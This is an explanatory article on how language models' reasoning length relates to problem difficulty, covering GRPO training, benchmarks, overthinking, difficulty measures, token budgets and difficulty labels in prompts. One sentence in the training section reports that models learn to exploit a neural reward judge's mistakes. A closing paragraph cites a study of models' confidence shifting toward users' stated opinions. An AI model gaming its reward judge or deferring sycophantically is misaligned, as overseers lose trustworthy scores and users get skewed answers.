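# Difficulty labels and self-estimated difficulty in setting how long language models reason

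## Reasoning models and the length of their reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. It may restate the problem, try an approach, check the result, and then try another. Its reasoning can run from a few dozen words to the length of a book chapter, and the length can depend on how hard the problem is or how hard someone says it is. A person can tell the model that a problem is easy, the model can predict the difficulty itself, or a separate program can estimate it beforehand. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with small open models and mathematics problems, because small models take less computation to train and a program can check numerical answers.

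### Tokens, traces and what they buy

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. A thousand tokens of English is about 750 words. A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes while working on a problem, before its final answer, and its reasoning length is the number of tokens in that trace. Many models mark the start and end of the trace, so a program can extract it and count its tokens. Some studies instead count the whole response, including the final answer.

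A model generates tokens one at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. A reasoning trace ten times as long therefore occupies the hardware for at least ten times as long, which costs more. The user also has to wait for the whole trace, because the answer comes after it.

The extra tokens can make a model more accurate. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on grade-school word problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer immediately. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so every later step can use a subtotal the model has already written. A model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into the few tokens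 of the answer. However, those early models could not recover once a solution went wrong.

Later models do sometimes recover, and recovering takes tokens. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that checks its steps, backs up and tries other approaches. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason in this way, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. These are different models, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to length. But Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 did and hardly helped. Separate short attempts do not build on one another as the steps of a single long trace can.

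A cleaner comparison uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which some models allow. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several models this way in *OptimalThinkingBench*. On a set of hard puzzles and competition problems, the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 18.9% with reasoning off and 55.5% with it on. On a set of simple questions, its score rose only from 96.9% to 98.3%, and reasoning took 1,632 tokens per question. The researchers chose the hard tasks because reasoning helps on them, and most of the simple questions because a model without a reasoning mode had answered them correctly eight times out of eight. The two results are therefore extremes, and most problems presumably fall between them.

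Accuracy also does not keep rising as reasoning traces get longer. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten responses per question from each of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, then ranked each model's ten responses to a question by length. One model, a small relative of DeepSeek-R1, was most accurate in its second-shortest responses on one set of mathematics problems and in its fourth-shortest on another, and its accuracy fell beyond those lengths. Part of the fall may be due to the limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, because a response cut off before reaching an answer counts as wrong. Still, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites several other studies in which accuracy rises and then falls with length.

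### Training on examples and training on results

Most experiments on reasoning length change a model's behavior through further training, and nearly all of these use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence.

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model problems paired with the responses it should give, and adjusts its parameters to make each next token of those responses more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the company that made DeepSeek-R1, reports using 776,000 such examples. Either people or another model can write the examples. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a family of small models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. These "distilled" models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, are often used in research on reasoning length. A model trained this way learns the style of its examples as well as their content, so long examples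 tend to produce long reasoning traces.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a supplied response. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better ones more probable. Mathematics suits this well because a program can compare the final answer with the known one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues used rules of this kind for reasoning tasks, with a second reward for putting the reasoning trace between the right markers. They avoided using a neural network as the judge because they found that a model in long training learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

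The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an attempt ought to earn. GRPO does without it. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each attempt then gets a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

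Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts that score above zero and lowers it for tokens in attempts that score below zero. It also limits how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from a reference copy.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and six are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The average is also the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct: 75%. GRPO therefore produces, at no extra cost, a number that many researchers go on to use as a measure of how hard the problem is for that model. Other outcomes of the same eight attempts look like this:

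| Correct attempts out of 8 | Pass rate | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0 | none |
| 6 | 75% | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 12.5% | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

A rare success on a hard problem is strongly reinforced, and a rare failure on an easy one is strongly penalized. When all eight attempts agree, every reward equals the average, so the group gives no information about what to change. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Problems that a given model solves on some attempts and fails on others are partially solvable problems. However, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A model with a true 75% chance of solving a problem will get all eight attempts right about one time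 in ten, making the problem look easier than it is.

The reward in this scheme does not depend on length, so a correct attempt of 900 tokens earns as much as one of 9,000. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with 16 attempts per question and 10,400 training steps. Its responses still grew steadily longer, while its accuracy on one hard competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in the run they doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been restricting the model's performance.

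According to Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning has become the dominant approach, but researchers still disagree about what the reinforcement learning adds. In some studies the original model matches the trained one if it gets enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that the training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. In other studies the trained model finds solutions that the original never produced. GRPO has been refined many times, but researchers still compare new methods with it. In October 2026, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reported that its method scored an average of 6.0 points higher than GRPO over five mathematics test sets.

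### The test sets

Four collections of problems account for most of the results.

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats (six).

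MATH-500 consists of 500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, each with a difficulty level from 1 to 5. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) likens level 1 to a competition for middle-school pupils and level 5 to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In the paper's tests, DeepSeek-R1 got 96.4% right on both GSM8K and MATH-500, but its responses averaged 1,056 tokens on GSM8K and 2,704 on MATH-500.

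The AIME is also used as a test set. Each paper has 15 problems with numerical answers, and human entrants, who are already strong students, averaged 6.2 out of 15 in 2025. A year's set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. Careful researchers therefore average over many attempts at each problem (Guo and colleagues used 64), and differences of a few percentage points from a single run mean very little.

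GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside it scored 34% after more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. Most studies use the Diamond subset, which contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

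How hard these benchmarks are depends on the model. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. The smallest model distilled from it, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9%, 28.9% and 33.8%, the last not far above chance. MATH-500 was already too easy to tell researchers much about large models, but it still separates easy problems from hard ones for a model of that smaller size, which is a good part of why experiments on difficulty keep using it.

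### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking means reasoning for longer than a problem needs. Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, what 2 plus 3 is. It had the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, working out the sum 13 times in all, with detours through binary and Roman numerals.

The pattern also appears outside trick cases. On three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, when a response from QwQ-32B-Preview or DeepSeek-R1 contained the right answer, its first solution was already right more than 92% of the time. This figure slightly overstates the waste, because it treats everything after the first right answer as surplus, while a model has no answer key to confirm that its first solution is right. Some checking is therefore useful. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) allows for this by counting as overthinking only those tokens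 that bring marginal gains or none. Even by that standard, there is a good deal of overthinking. Every reasoning model that Aggarwal and colleagues tested used at least 100 tokens of reasoning on simple questions, such as converting a metre into centimetres, and most used more than 1,300.

Underthinking is the opposite fault, stopping before the reasoning that the problem needed. A model that names the shortest route through a maze at once, without tracing the alternatives, will often name a wrong one. Size does not make up for it. On the hard set from Aggarwal and colleagues, which includes puzzles of this kind, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning off scored below a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family with reasoning on, 18.9% against 29.2%. (They used this very pair to select the tasks, so the direction of the result is no surprise. That such tasks exist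 is the point.)

"Underthinking" also has a second meaning, which can mislead. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to a model that drops a promising idea too soon and switches to another. In the paper's example, QwQ-32B-Preview found a workable approach within its first 411 tokens, abandoned it, and ended with a wrong answer after 7,681. That trace was already long, and a larger token allowance would not obviously have helped, so failure on a hard problem does not necessarily mean the model had too few tokens.

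### Who judges the difficulty

Avoiding both faults requires judging how hard a problem is before the model has finished working on it. A difficulty label is an explicit statement of that judgement, and it can come from three sources.

A person can supply the difficulty estimate by writing in the prompt that the problem is easy or by passing on a level that a contest organiser assigned. People also judge difficulty implicitly whenever they choose between a reasoning model and a faster one, though Aggarwal and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect users to make this choice for every query. The model can also estimate difficulty itself, before or during its reasoning, and can be trained to write the estimate as a tag before the reasoning begins. The estimate can also come from a separate source, either a small program that routes each question to a suitable model or mode, or a record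 of how often the model solved the problem on earlier attempts.

A teacher knows what students find hard, which may not be what a language model finds hard. A tally of the model's past attempts at a question measures difficulty for that model, but no tally exists for a new question. The model can always estimate difficulty itself, but its estimates may be wrong on the same questions as its answers.

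The case for matching reasoning length to judged difficulty, whether the judgement comes from a label or from the model itself, is clearer for easy problems such as two plus three than for hard ones. A hard problem may be so far beyond a model that a longer trace only uses more tokens, and wrongly judging a problem easy can cut off reasoning that would have succeeded. A label also has to improve on what the model does unprompted. DeepSeek-R1, trained with no reward for brevity, already used fewer than 100 tokens on 1+1, fewer than 7,000 on the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Guo and colleagues guessed that building a token budget into training would widen that spread. Aggarwal and colleagues tried several ways of matching effort to the question, including special prompts, rewards for brevity and a program that chooses a mode for each question, but gains on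 simple questions often came with losses on hard ones.

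## What makes a problem hard, and whether hard problems need longer reasoning

Matching reasoning length to difficulty requires a measure of difficulty. Researchers use at least four, and these can rank the same problems in different orders, so "harder problems need more tokens" may be true under one measure but false under another. The claim can also mean either that models do reason for longer on harder problems or that they should, and each of these needs its own evidence.

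### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is a person's judgement of how hard a problem is for people. Teachers and contest organisers sort problems into levels, such as the five in MATH-500. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) does the same for HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved research problems. Level 0 holds problems that mathematicians have solved. Level 1 holds those that known techniques will probably solve, level 2 those that need significant new insight, and level 3 those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. The researchers assigned the levels from their own knowledge of each field and offer them as a guide, not a precise score.

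An error rate describes difficulty for a model. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *ThoughtTerminator*, have a model attempt a question n times and define

difficulty = number of wrong answers ÷ n

which is 1 minus the pass rate. They also average this figure over several models, so that it depends less on any one of them. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, refine the idea for a set of 820 problems written at Meta, most of which combine several kinds of everyday reasoning. They fit a statistical model that gives every AI system an ability and every problem a difficulty. A problem's difficulty is the ability at which they would expect a system to earn half marks. This allows for the fact that some systems fail to complete some problems. Any error rate still depends on the conditions of the test, including how many tokens the model could use.

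Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, object that measures based on repeated attempts or average trace length mix up what a problem requires with how wordy a model is and how one samples from it. They measure the shortest reasoning that suffices for a correct answer. They take one reasoning trace and cut it after the first line, after the second, and so on. At each cut they append a phrase that makes the model answer at once, and they compare its answer with the correct one. Then

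difficulty = smallest number of lines after which the forced answer is correct

The measure is the number of lines of reasoning before the first cut at which the model's forced answer is correct. It is zero if the model can answer without any reasoning and undefined if every forced answer is wrong. The measure counts lines because they correspond to steps of reasoning better than tokens do.

A model may hit on the right option out of four by luck, since a trace of 100 lines gives it 101 chances. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if guessing were the cause, answers that are right early and wrong at the end would be more common on multiple-choice questions. In their tests on questions about images, they were less common, occurring in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of cases where the model had to write its own answer.

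*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) defines difficulty without running a model. It describes a task as a finite automaton, an imaginary machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to its next state each time it reads a symbol. To find whether 00110 contains an even or odd number of 1s, the machine needs two states, "even" and "odd", and makes five moves, one per digit. The number of moves is the run length. A string of 1,000 digits would have a run length of 1,000 and still need only two states. In a puzzle about people swapping objects, the number of swaps sets the run length and the number of objects sets the number of states. Because run length and the number of states can vary independently, researchers can ask which of them calls for more reasoning. However, few everyday problems come with such a description.

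### One problem, three verdicts

An invented example is the question of how many times a clerk writes the digit 3 when she writes out the whole numbers from 1 to 60. Six of the numbers end in 3 and ten have 3 as their tens digit, so the answer is 16. The number 33 is correctly counted twice because it contains two 3s.

A teacher might rate this question level 1 out of 5 for difficulty. Suppose a small model tries it ten times, giving the correct answer, 16, four times and 15 the other six. Its error rate is 60%, so the question is harder for this model than many that the teacher would rate level 4. A larger model might get all ten attempts right, for an error rate of zero. The average error rate across the two models would then be 30%.

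In one of the small model's failed attempts, line 1 restates the question, line 2 lists the six numbers that end in 3, and line 3 lists the ten from 30 to 39. If the model were forced to answer at this point, it would give 16, which is correct. Instead, on line 4 it treats the appearance of 33 on both lists as a mistake, and after another 36 lines it answers 15. The shortest sufficient reasoning is three lines, so by this measure the question is easy, even though the attempt failed.

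Setting the reasoning length from the teacher's level would allow a short trace, while setting it from the error rate would allow a long one. The third measure shows that the long trace would not help, since the model already had the answer and abandoned it as it kept reasoning. Run length would not determine the right trace length either, because it depends on how one sets up the machine. Going through the numbers one by one takes 60 steps, while counting by digit takes two counts and a sum.

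### Where experts and models disagree

Disagreements of this kind are common in real test sets. In *Think Smart, Not Hard*, Sheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Their 1,000 questions came with difficulty levels from human experts. They gave each question a second label by asking four models to answer it once and counting how many were correct.

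The two labels matched on only 273 questions, fewer than the about 305 matches expected if the same labels had been assigned at random. Of the 258 questions the experts rated easy, 93 were hard for the models, and of the 232 they rated hard, 92 were easy for the models.

The choice of label also changes how length appears to vary with difficulty. These are the average output lengths of the four models, in tokens:

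| Model | Experts: easy | Experts: medium | Experts: hard | Models: easy | Models: medium | Models: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 60 | 68 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 152 | 80 | 122 | 90 | 122 | 135 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 95 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 59 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 760 | 542 | 628 | 526 | 664 | 769 |

With the model-based labels, three of the models write more as difficulty rises, and Qwen2-Audio's output length hardly changes. With the experts' labels, Sheng and colleagues say medium questions got the shortest reasoning, but this is true only of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both wrote most on the "easy" questions. Kimi-Audio wrote less as the experts' rating rose, and Qwen2-Audio wrote slightly more.

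Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote least on the questions that the experts rated medium because those were, on the whole, the easiest for it. It got 77.6% of them right, compared with 52.3% of the questions rated easy and 55.6% of those rated hard. Of the 510 questions rated medium, 338 were easy for the models. Setting reasoning length from the experts' ratings would have shortened the reasoning on many questions that the models got wrong.

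The model-based labels have their own weakness, because they come from the same four models whose lengths are in the table, and each model answered each question only once. If a model writes more when it is going wrong, the labels and the lengths will rise together for that reason alone.

### Whether models do reason longer on harder problems

When difficulty is measured by error rate, harder problems usually need longer reasoning. Pu and colleagues found that error rates and token use rose together on MATH-500, GPQA and a set of logic-grid puzzles called ZebraLogic. Patel and colleagues found that the average number of tokens per problem grows roughly exponentially with fitted difficulty, in essentially every model and at every effort setting. Their count includes tokens from the question as well as the response, and some of their problems come with images or documents, so longer questions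 may explain part of the growth. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces were also longer on hard competition problems than on simple sums.

Response lengths vary a great deal around these averages, even when a model answers the same question more than once, and difficulty cannot explain differences between those answers. Pu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's longest and shortest responses to each question. Across all questions, the gap averaged 5,730 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 13,662 for QwQ-32B.

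The average trend also doesn't show that a model has assessed the difficulty and planned accordingly. Wrong attempts tend to be longer than correct ones. On HorizonMath, DeepSeek V4 Pro's wrong attempts averaged 63,000 tokens and its correct ones 24,700, and Wang and colleagues report that wrong attempts were also longer on average for all seven models they compared. Problems with high error rates include more of these long wrong attempts, which raises their average length even if the model treats every problem alike.

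At the far end of the scale the trend can reverse. This table gives the average output on failed attempts at HorizonMath problems, in thousands of tokens:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
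| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 27% to 36% fewer tokens at level 3 than at level 0, while Kimi K2.6 used slightly more. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 34,900 tokens at level 0, 51,200 at level 1 and 26,900 at level 3. For this model, Wang and colleagues give only the average over all attempts.

Wang and colleagues counted words in the open models' traces that signal a change of approach. They found that GLM 5.1 changed approach 1.04 times per thousand tokens at level 0 and 3.00 times at level 3. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 also changed approach more often as the level rose. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the models give up on each approach sooner. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail" before submitting a guess. The evidence is thin in places because each model attempted each problem only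 once and level 0 has only ten problems.

Using fewer tokens on the hardest problems may be sensible, since a model can't solve some of them at any practical length. However, GPT-5.6 Sol Max found new solutions to six of the unsolved problems, three at level 1 and three at level 2. It averaged 37,100 tokens per problem over the whole set, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 61,800 and solved none of the unsolved problems, so short reasoning probably wasn't why DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on them.

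### Whether harder problems repay longer reasoning

Finding out how long a model should reason requires measuring accuracy as well as length. Lee and colleagues did this for ten tasks that can be described as automata, including matching brackets, following directions on a grid and tracing short programs. They grouped each model's responses by length and found the length at which accuracy peaked. They then varied the run length and the number of states to see how the peak moved.

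The best length rose with the run length. The linear correlation between the two averaged 0.80 across 11 models and was at least 0.60 in every model. The correlation between the best length and the number of states averaged 0.23 but varied widely, from −0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B, so the relationship was strong in some models but inconsistent across them.

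This makes sense if a model uses its trace to keep track of its progress. Each swap of objects needs a new entry in the trace, so more swaps take more tokens. More objects to choose from make each entry harder to get right, but not necessarily much longer. A problem can therefore be hard in a way that more tokens do little to help.

The best length was also predictable enough to be somewhat useful. Lee and colleagues estimated it from the run length and number of states, then kept only responses near the estimate. Accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and did not change for Llama-3.1-8B. They chose tasks that the models could mostly solve, so the study has little bearing on problems near or beyond a model's limit.

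In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied questions across the whole range of difficulty. They drew 64 responses to every question in GSM8K and MATH-500 from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and sorted the questions by pass rate. They then compared long and short responses to the same question, measuring each length against the average length of that question's correct responses.

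Accuracy depended on response length mainly for questions with a pass rate between 25% and 75%. On these questions, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell as responses got shorter or longer than that. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on questions with a higher pass rate, dropping slightly for very long responses, and stayed low at every length on questions with a lower pass rate. Two small Gemma 4 models and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave broadly similar results, though the pattern was less clear in some of them.

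Part of this pattern follows from how He and colleagues sorted the questions. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, its accuracy cannot be much lower at any common response length, and if it solves a question 5% of the time, its accuracy cannot be much higher. The analysis also leaves out questions with fewer than three correct responses, so the flat line for hard questions excludes those the model never solved. The model also determined the length of its own responses, so a response may be long because of an early mistake. Nobody tested whether the model could solve a hard question if allowed more than 16,384 tokens.

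On MATH-500, 36 of the 500 questions fell in the middle range for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 20 for the 4-billion and 23 for the 8-billion. On GSM8K, the count was between 25 and 82 out of 1,319. So length made a real difference to accuracy on about 2% to 7% of the questions in these two sets. A harder set would contain more such questions. For models of these sizes on school mathematics, the main benefit of adjusting length is saving tokens on questions they get right anyway.

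He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to give shorter responses, by rewarding correct answers and subtracting an amount proportional to length. Responses got shorter at every level of difficulty, and accuracy rose on many questions with a pass rate between 25% and 75%. The researchers suggest that long responses had been adding steps that overrode a correct line of reasoning. But ordinary GRPO training, which doesn't reward brevity, also cut this model's average response length on MATH-500 from 5,246 tokens to 3,830 and raised its accuracy from 86.5% to 87.7%, so the length penalty can't be the only cause of the shorter responses and higher accuracy.

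Penalizing length on every question, or rewarding it on every question, also caused problems later in training. Under the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model first wrote less and then began to write more, mostly in wrong answers. Under the reward, its responses became more repetitive as they grew longer later in training.

Their alternative, called CARE, makes no assumption that harder means longer. It splits GRPO's 16 attempts at each question into the eight shortest and the eight longest and compares how many in each half are correct:

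reward = correctness (1 or 0) + direction × (length ÷ maximum length)

The direction is −1 if the shorter half of the attempts did better, +1 if the longer half did, and 0 if they tied. For example, if six of the short attempts and three of the long ones are correct, the direction is −1, and a correct attempt that uses a quarter of the maximum length earns 0.75.

Averaged over MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% with 6,907 tokens after CARE training, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens after ordinary GRPO, and 52.7% and 11,078 tokens before training. The best competing method that adjusts length by pass rate scored 54.9%, but CARE's lead over it shrank to 0.8 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. The direction is also noisy. When He and colleagues recomputed it from eight of the 16 attempts, it matched the original only about 74%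 of the time, excluding ties.

Caldarella and colleagues report the clearest case of a model writing longer reasoning than it needed on one benchmark than on another. Qwen3's traces averaged 125.5 lines on GPQA and 372.5 on AIME 2025, but the shortest sufficient reasoning averaged 28.9 lines on GPQA and 29.9 on the AIME. For Intern-S1, the other text model they tested, the shortest sufficient reasoning rose from 30.9 lines on GPQA to 144.9 on the AIME, so that model did need longer reasoning for the competition problems.

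In a third of its AIME attempts, Qwen3 reached a correct answer, kept reasoning, and finished with a wrong one. Stopping at the first correct line would have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%, but finding that line requires the answer key. A practical alternative is to stop once the forced answer has stayed the same for several lines. This shortened the image models' traces but slightly lowered their accuracy.

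### Dividing a limited budget

A company that serves many users has to divide limited computation among many problems. The best division depends on the marginal gain on each problem, which is how much the next few tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer.

Suppose there are three problems, with these invented chances of success:

| Tokens allowed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
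| 16 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 32 | 55% | 20% | 1% |
| 48 | 80% | 34% | 3% |
| 64 | 88% | 46% | 6% |
| 80 | 90% | 56% | 10% |
| 96 | 90% | 64% | 15% |

An easy, a medium and a hard problem share 144 tokens, divided into blocks of 16, and each problem starts with one block. A second block would add 35 points on the easy problem, 15 on the medium one and 1 on the hard one, so the next block goes to the easy problem. The block after that also goes there, adding 25 points. A fourth block there would add only 8, so the remaining four go to the medium problem, where they add 15, 14, 12 and 10. The easy problem ends with 48 tokens, the medium one with 80 and the hard one with 16, and the expected number of correct answers is 1.36. An equal division gives 1.17. Giving harder problems more tokens, with 16 for the easy problem, 48 for the medium one and 80 for the hard one, gives 0.64.

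In general, the aim is to choose the allowances b₁, b₂ and so on to maximise

p₁(b₁) + p₂(b₂) + … subject to b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

where p is each problem's chance of success at a given allowance and B is the total budget. If another block would add more to one problem than the last block added to a second, moving it raises the total. The best division is one where no such move helps. With a large budget, the easy problem reaches its ceiling and the extra tokens go to the harder ones, so the usual advice is right when tokens are plentiful and can be badly wrong when they are scarce. Taking one block at a time can also miss a problem whose chance of success stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps. And a person with a single hard question has no easy one to trade it against.

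Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They generated 100 traces for each question and forced an answer every 16 tokens up to 256, which gave them each question's chance of success at 16 lengths. They labelled a question easy if its chance of success at 256 tokens was in the top fifth (about 84% or more), hard if it was in the bottom fifth (about 18% or less), and medium otherwise.

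Given these measured chances of success, the best division of a small budget gave most of the tokens to easy questions. As the budget grew, the extra tokens went to medium questions and then to hard ones. Success on easy questions rose sharply between 16 and 96 tokens and then levelled off, while success on hard questions stayed near zero until the largest token allowances. However, 256 tokens is very little for this kind of model. The full DeepSeek-R1 averages about 1,000 on GSM8K, and some of the "hard" questions may have solutions that are too long to fit. The result supports giving tokens to easy questions first when tokens are very scarce, but it does not show that hard questions are a poor use of tokens when there are enough to finish them.

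A real system has to predict these chances from the question. One of the two methods Brown and colleagues tried was a small network that predicts the chance of success at each length from the model's internal activations. Its predictions correlated with the true values at up to 0.74. Dividing tokens according to these predictions worked better than dividing them equally when the average allowance was below about 96 tokens, but worse when it was larger.

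The other way was to use a classifier that reads the question and labels it easy, medium or hard. A fine-tuned copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the right label for 66.3% of the test questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, given one example of each label, scored 41.6%. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 58.7%, because 760 of the 1,294 test questions were medium, so the fine-tuned model was only slightly better than that and o4-mini was worse. The prompt for o4-mini also told it to choose the harder label wherever it could argue for one, which probably lowered its score.

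Dividing the budget by rough label nevertheless worked better than dividing it by detailed prediction, at every budget the researchers compared. The scheduler gave all questions with the same label the same allowance, based on results for such questions in the training data, and this beat an equal division by up to 7.9 percentage points with the same total budget. Brown and colleagues think errors in the labels do less harm because labeling a medium question as easy changes its allowance only a little, whereas a small error in a predicted curve can send tokens to the wrong question.

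## Telling a model how hard the problem is

Brown and colleagues' scheduler sets each question's token allowance from outside the model. A simpler approach is to state the difficulty in the prompt and let the model set its own reasoning length. Anyone with a chatbot can do this, and the model needs no extra training. The effect depends on the exact wording and on how the model has learned to respond to such statements.

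### What a prompt can contain

Four kinds of sentence can change reasoning length, and people often mix them:

| Kind of sentence | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about difficulty | "This problem is hard." | What that implies for its reasoning |
| Conditional instruction | "Be quick if the problem is easy." | Whether the problem is easy |
| Effort instruction | "Think hard." | How much extra reasoning to do |
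| Token limit | "Use at most 512 tokens." | How to fit the work into that space |

Only a factual statement, such as "This is hard", counts as stating the difficulty. A conditional instruction leaves the model to judge the difficulty, while effort instructions and token limits don't mention it. "This is hard, so think carefully" combines a factual statement with an effort instruction, so if the model then reasons for longer, either part may be the cause.

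Effort instructions alone can have large effects. Raindrop's *think harder*, an undated blog post from a software vendor, describes adding "think hard" to three easy problems, such as counting the arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI. At the low effort setting, the phrase raised Claude Opus 5's total from 424 tokens to 704, more than the 662 it used at the high setting without the phrase. The sample is tiny, and such easy problems leave almost no room for accuracy to improve. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that urging models to make an effort improved the judged quality of their essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations.

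A bare fact asks for nothing, so its effect depends on how the model takes it.

### Information or request

A model told that a problem is hard might treat this as information to weigh against its own estimate of the difficulty, or as a request for the long response that usually goes with hard problems.

If the label is information, its effect should depend on how obvious the difficulty already is and how reliable the source is. Suppose a source labels problems correctly 80% of the time. After it labels a problem hard,

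chance that the problem is hard = (prior × 0.8) ÷ (prior × 0.8 + (1 − prior) × 0.2)

where the prior is the chance the model would have given before seeing the label. With a prior of 50%, the label raises the chance to 80%. For a sum like two plus three, with a prior of perhaps 2%, it raises the chance only to 7.5%. If the source is right no more often than a coin toss, the label changes nothing in either case.

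Information about difficulty should affect how a model reasons as well as how long it reasons. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), a paper in economic theory, analyses a solver who divides effort among approaches that may be invalid. A valid approach tends to succeed quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard, so a lack of success may mean that the approach is wrong or just that the problem is hard.

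As an invented example, suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being valid. If it is valid, each thousand tokens spent on it has a 50% chance of solving an easy problem and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. After 3,000 tokens without success, the chance that the approach is valid falls to 11% on an easy problem but only to 42% on a hard one. A solver who knows the problem is easy should probably try something else, while one who knows it is hard has more reason to continue. A reliable difficulty label could therefore help with the kind of underthinking in which a model drops a promising idea too soon.

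Models seem to weigh some outside statements in roughly this way. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on questions where the user offered an opinion about the answer. The opinions raised the models' confidence most on hard questions and least on the easiest. The source of a correct opinion and how certain the user sounded also mattered most on harder questions. But models may not treat opinions about difficulty the same way as opinions about answers.

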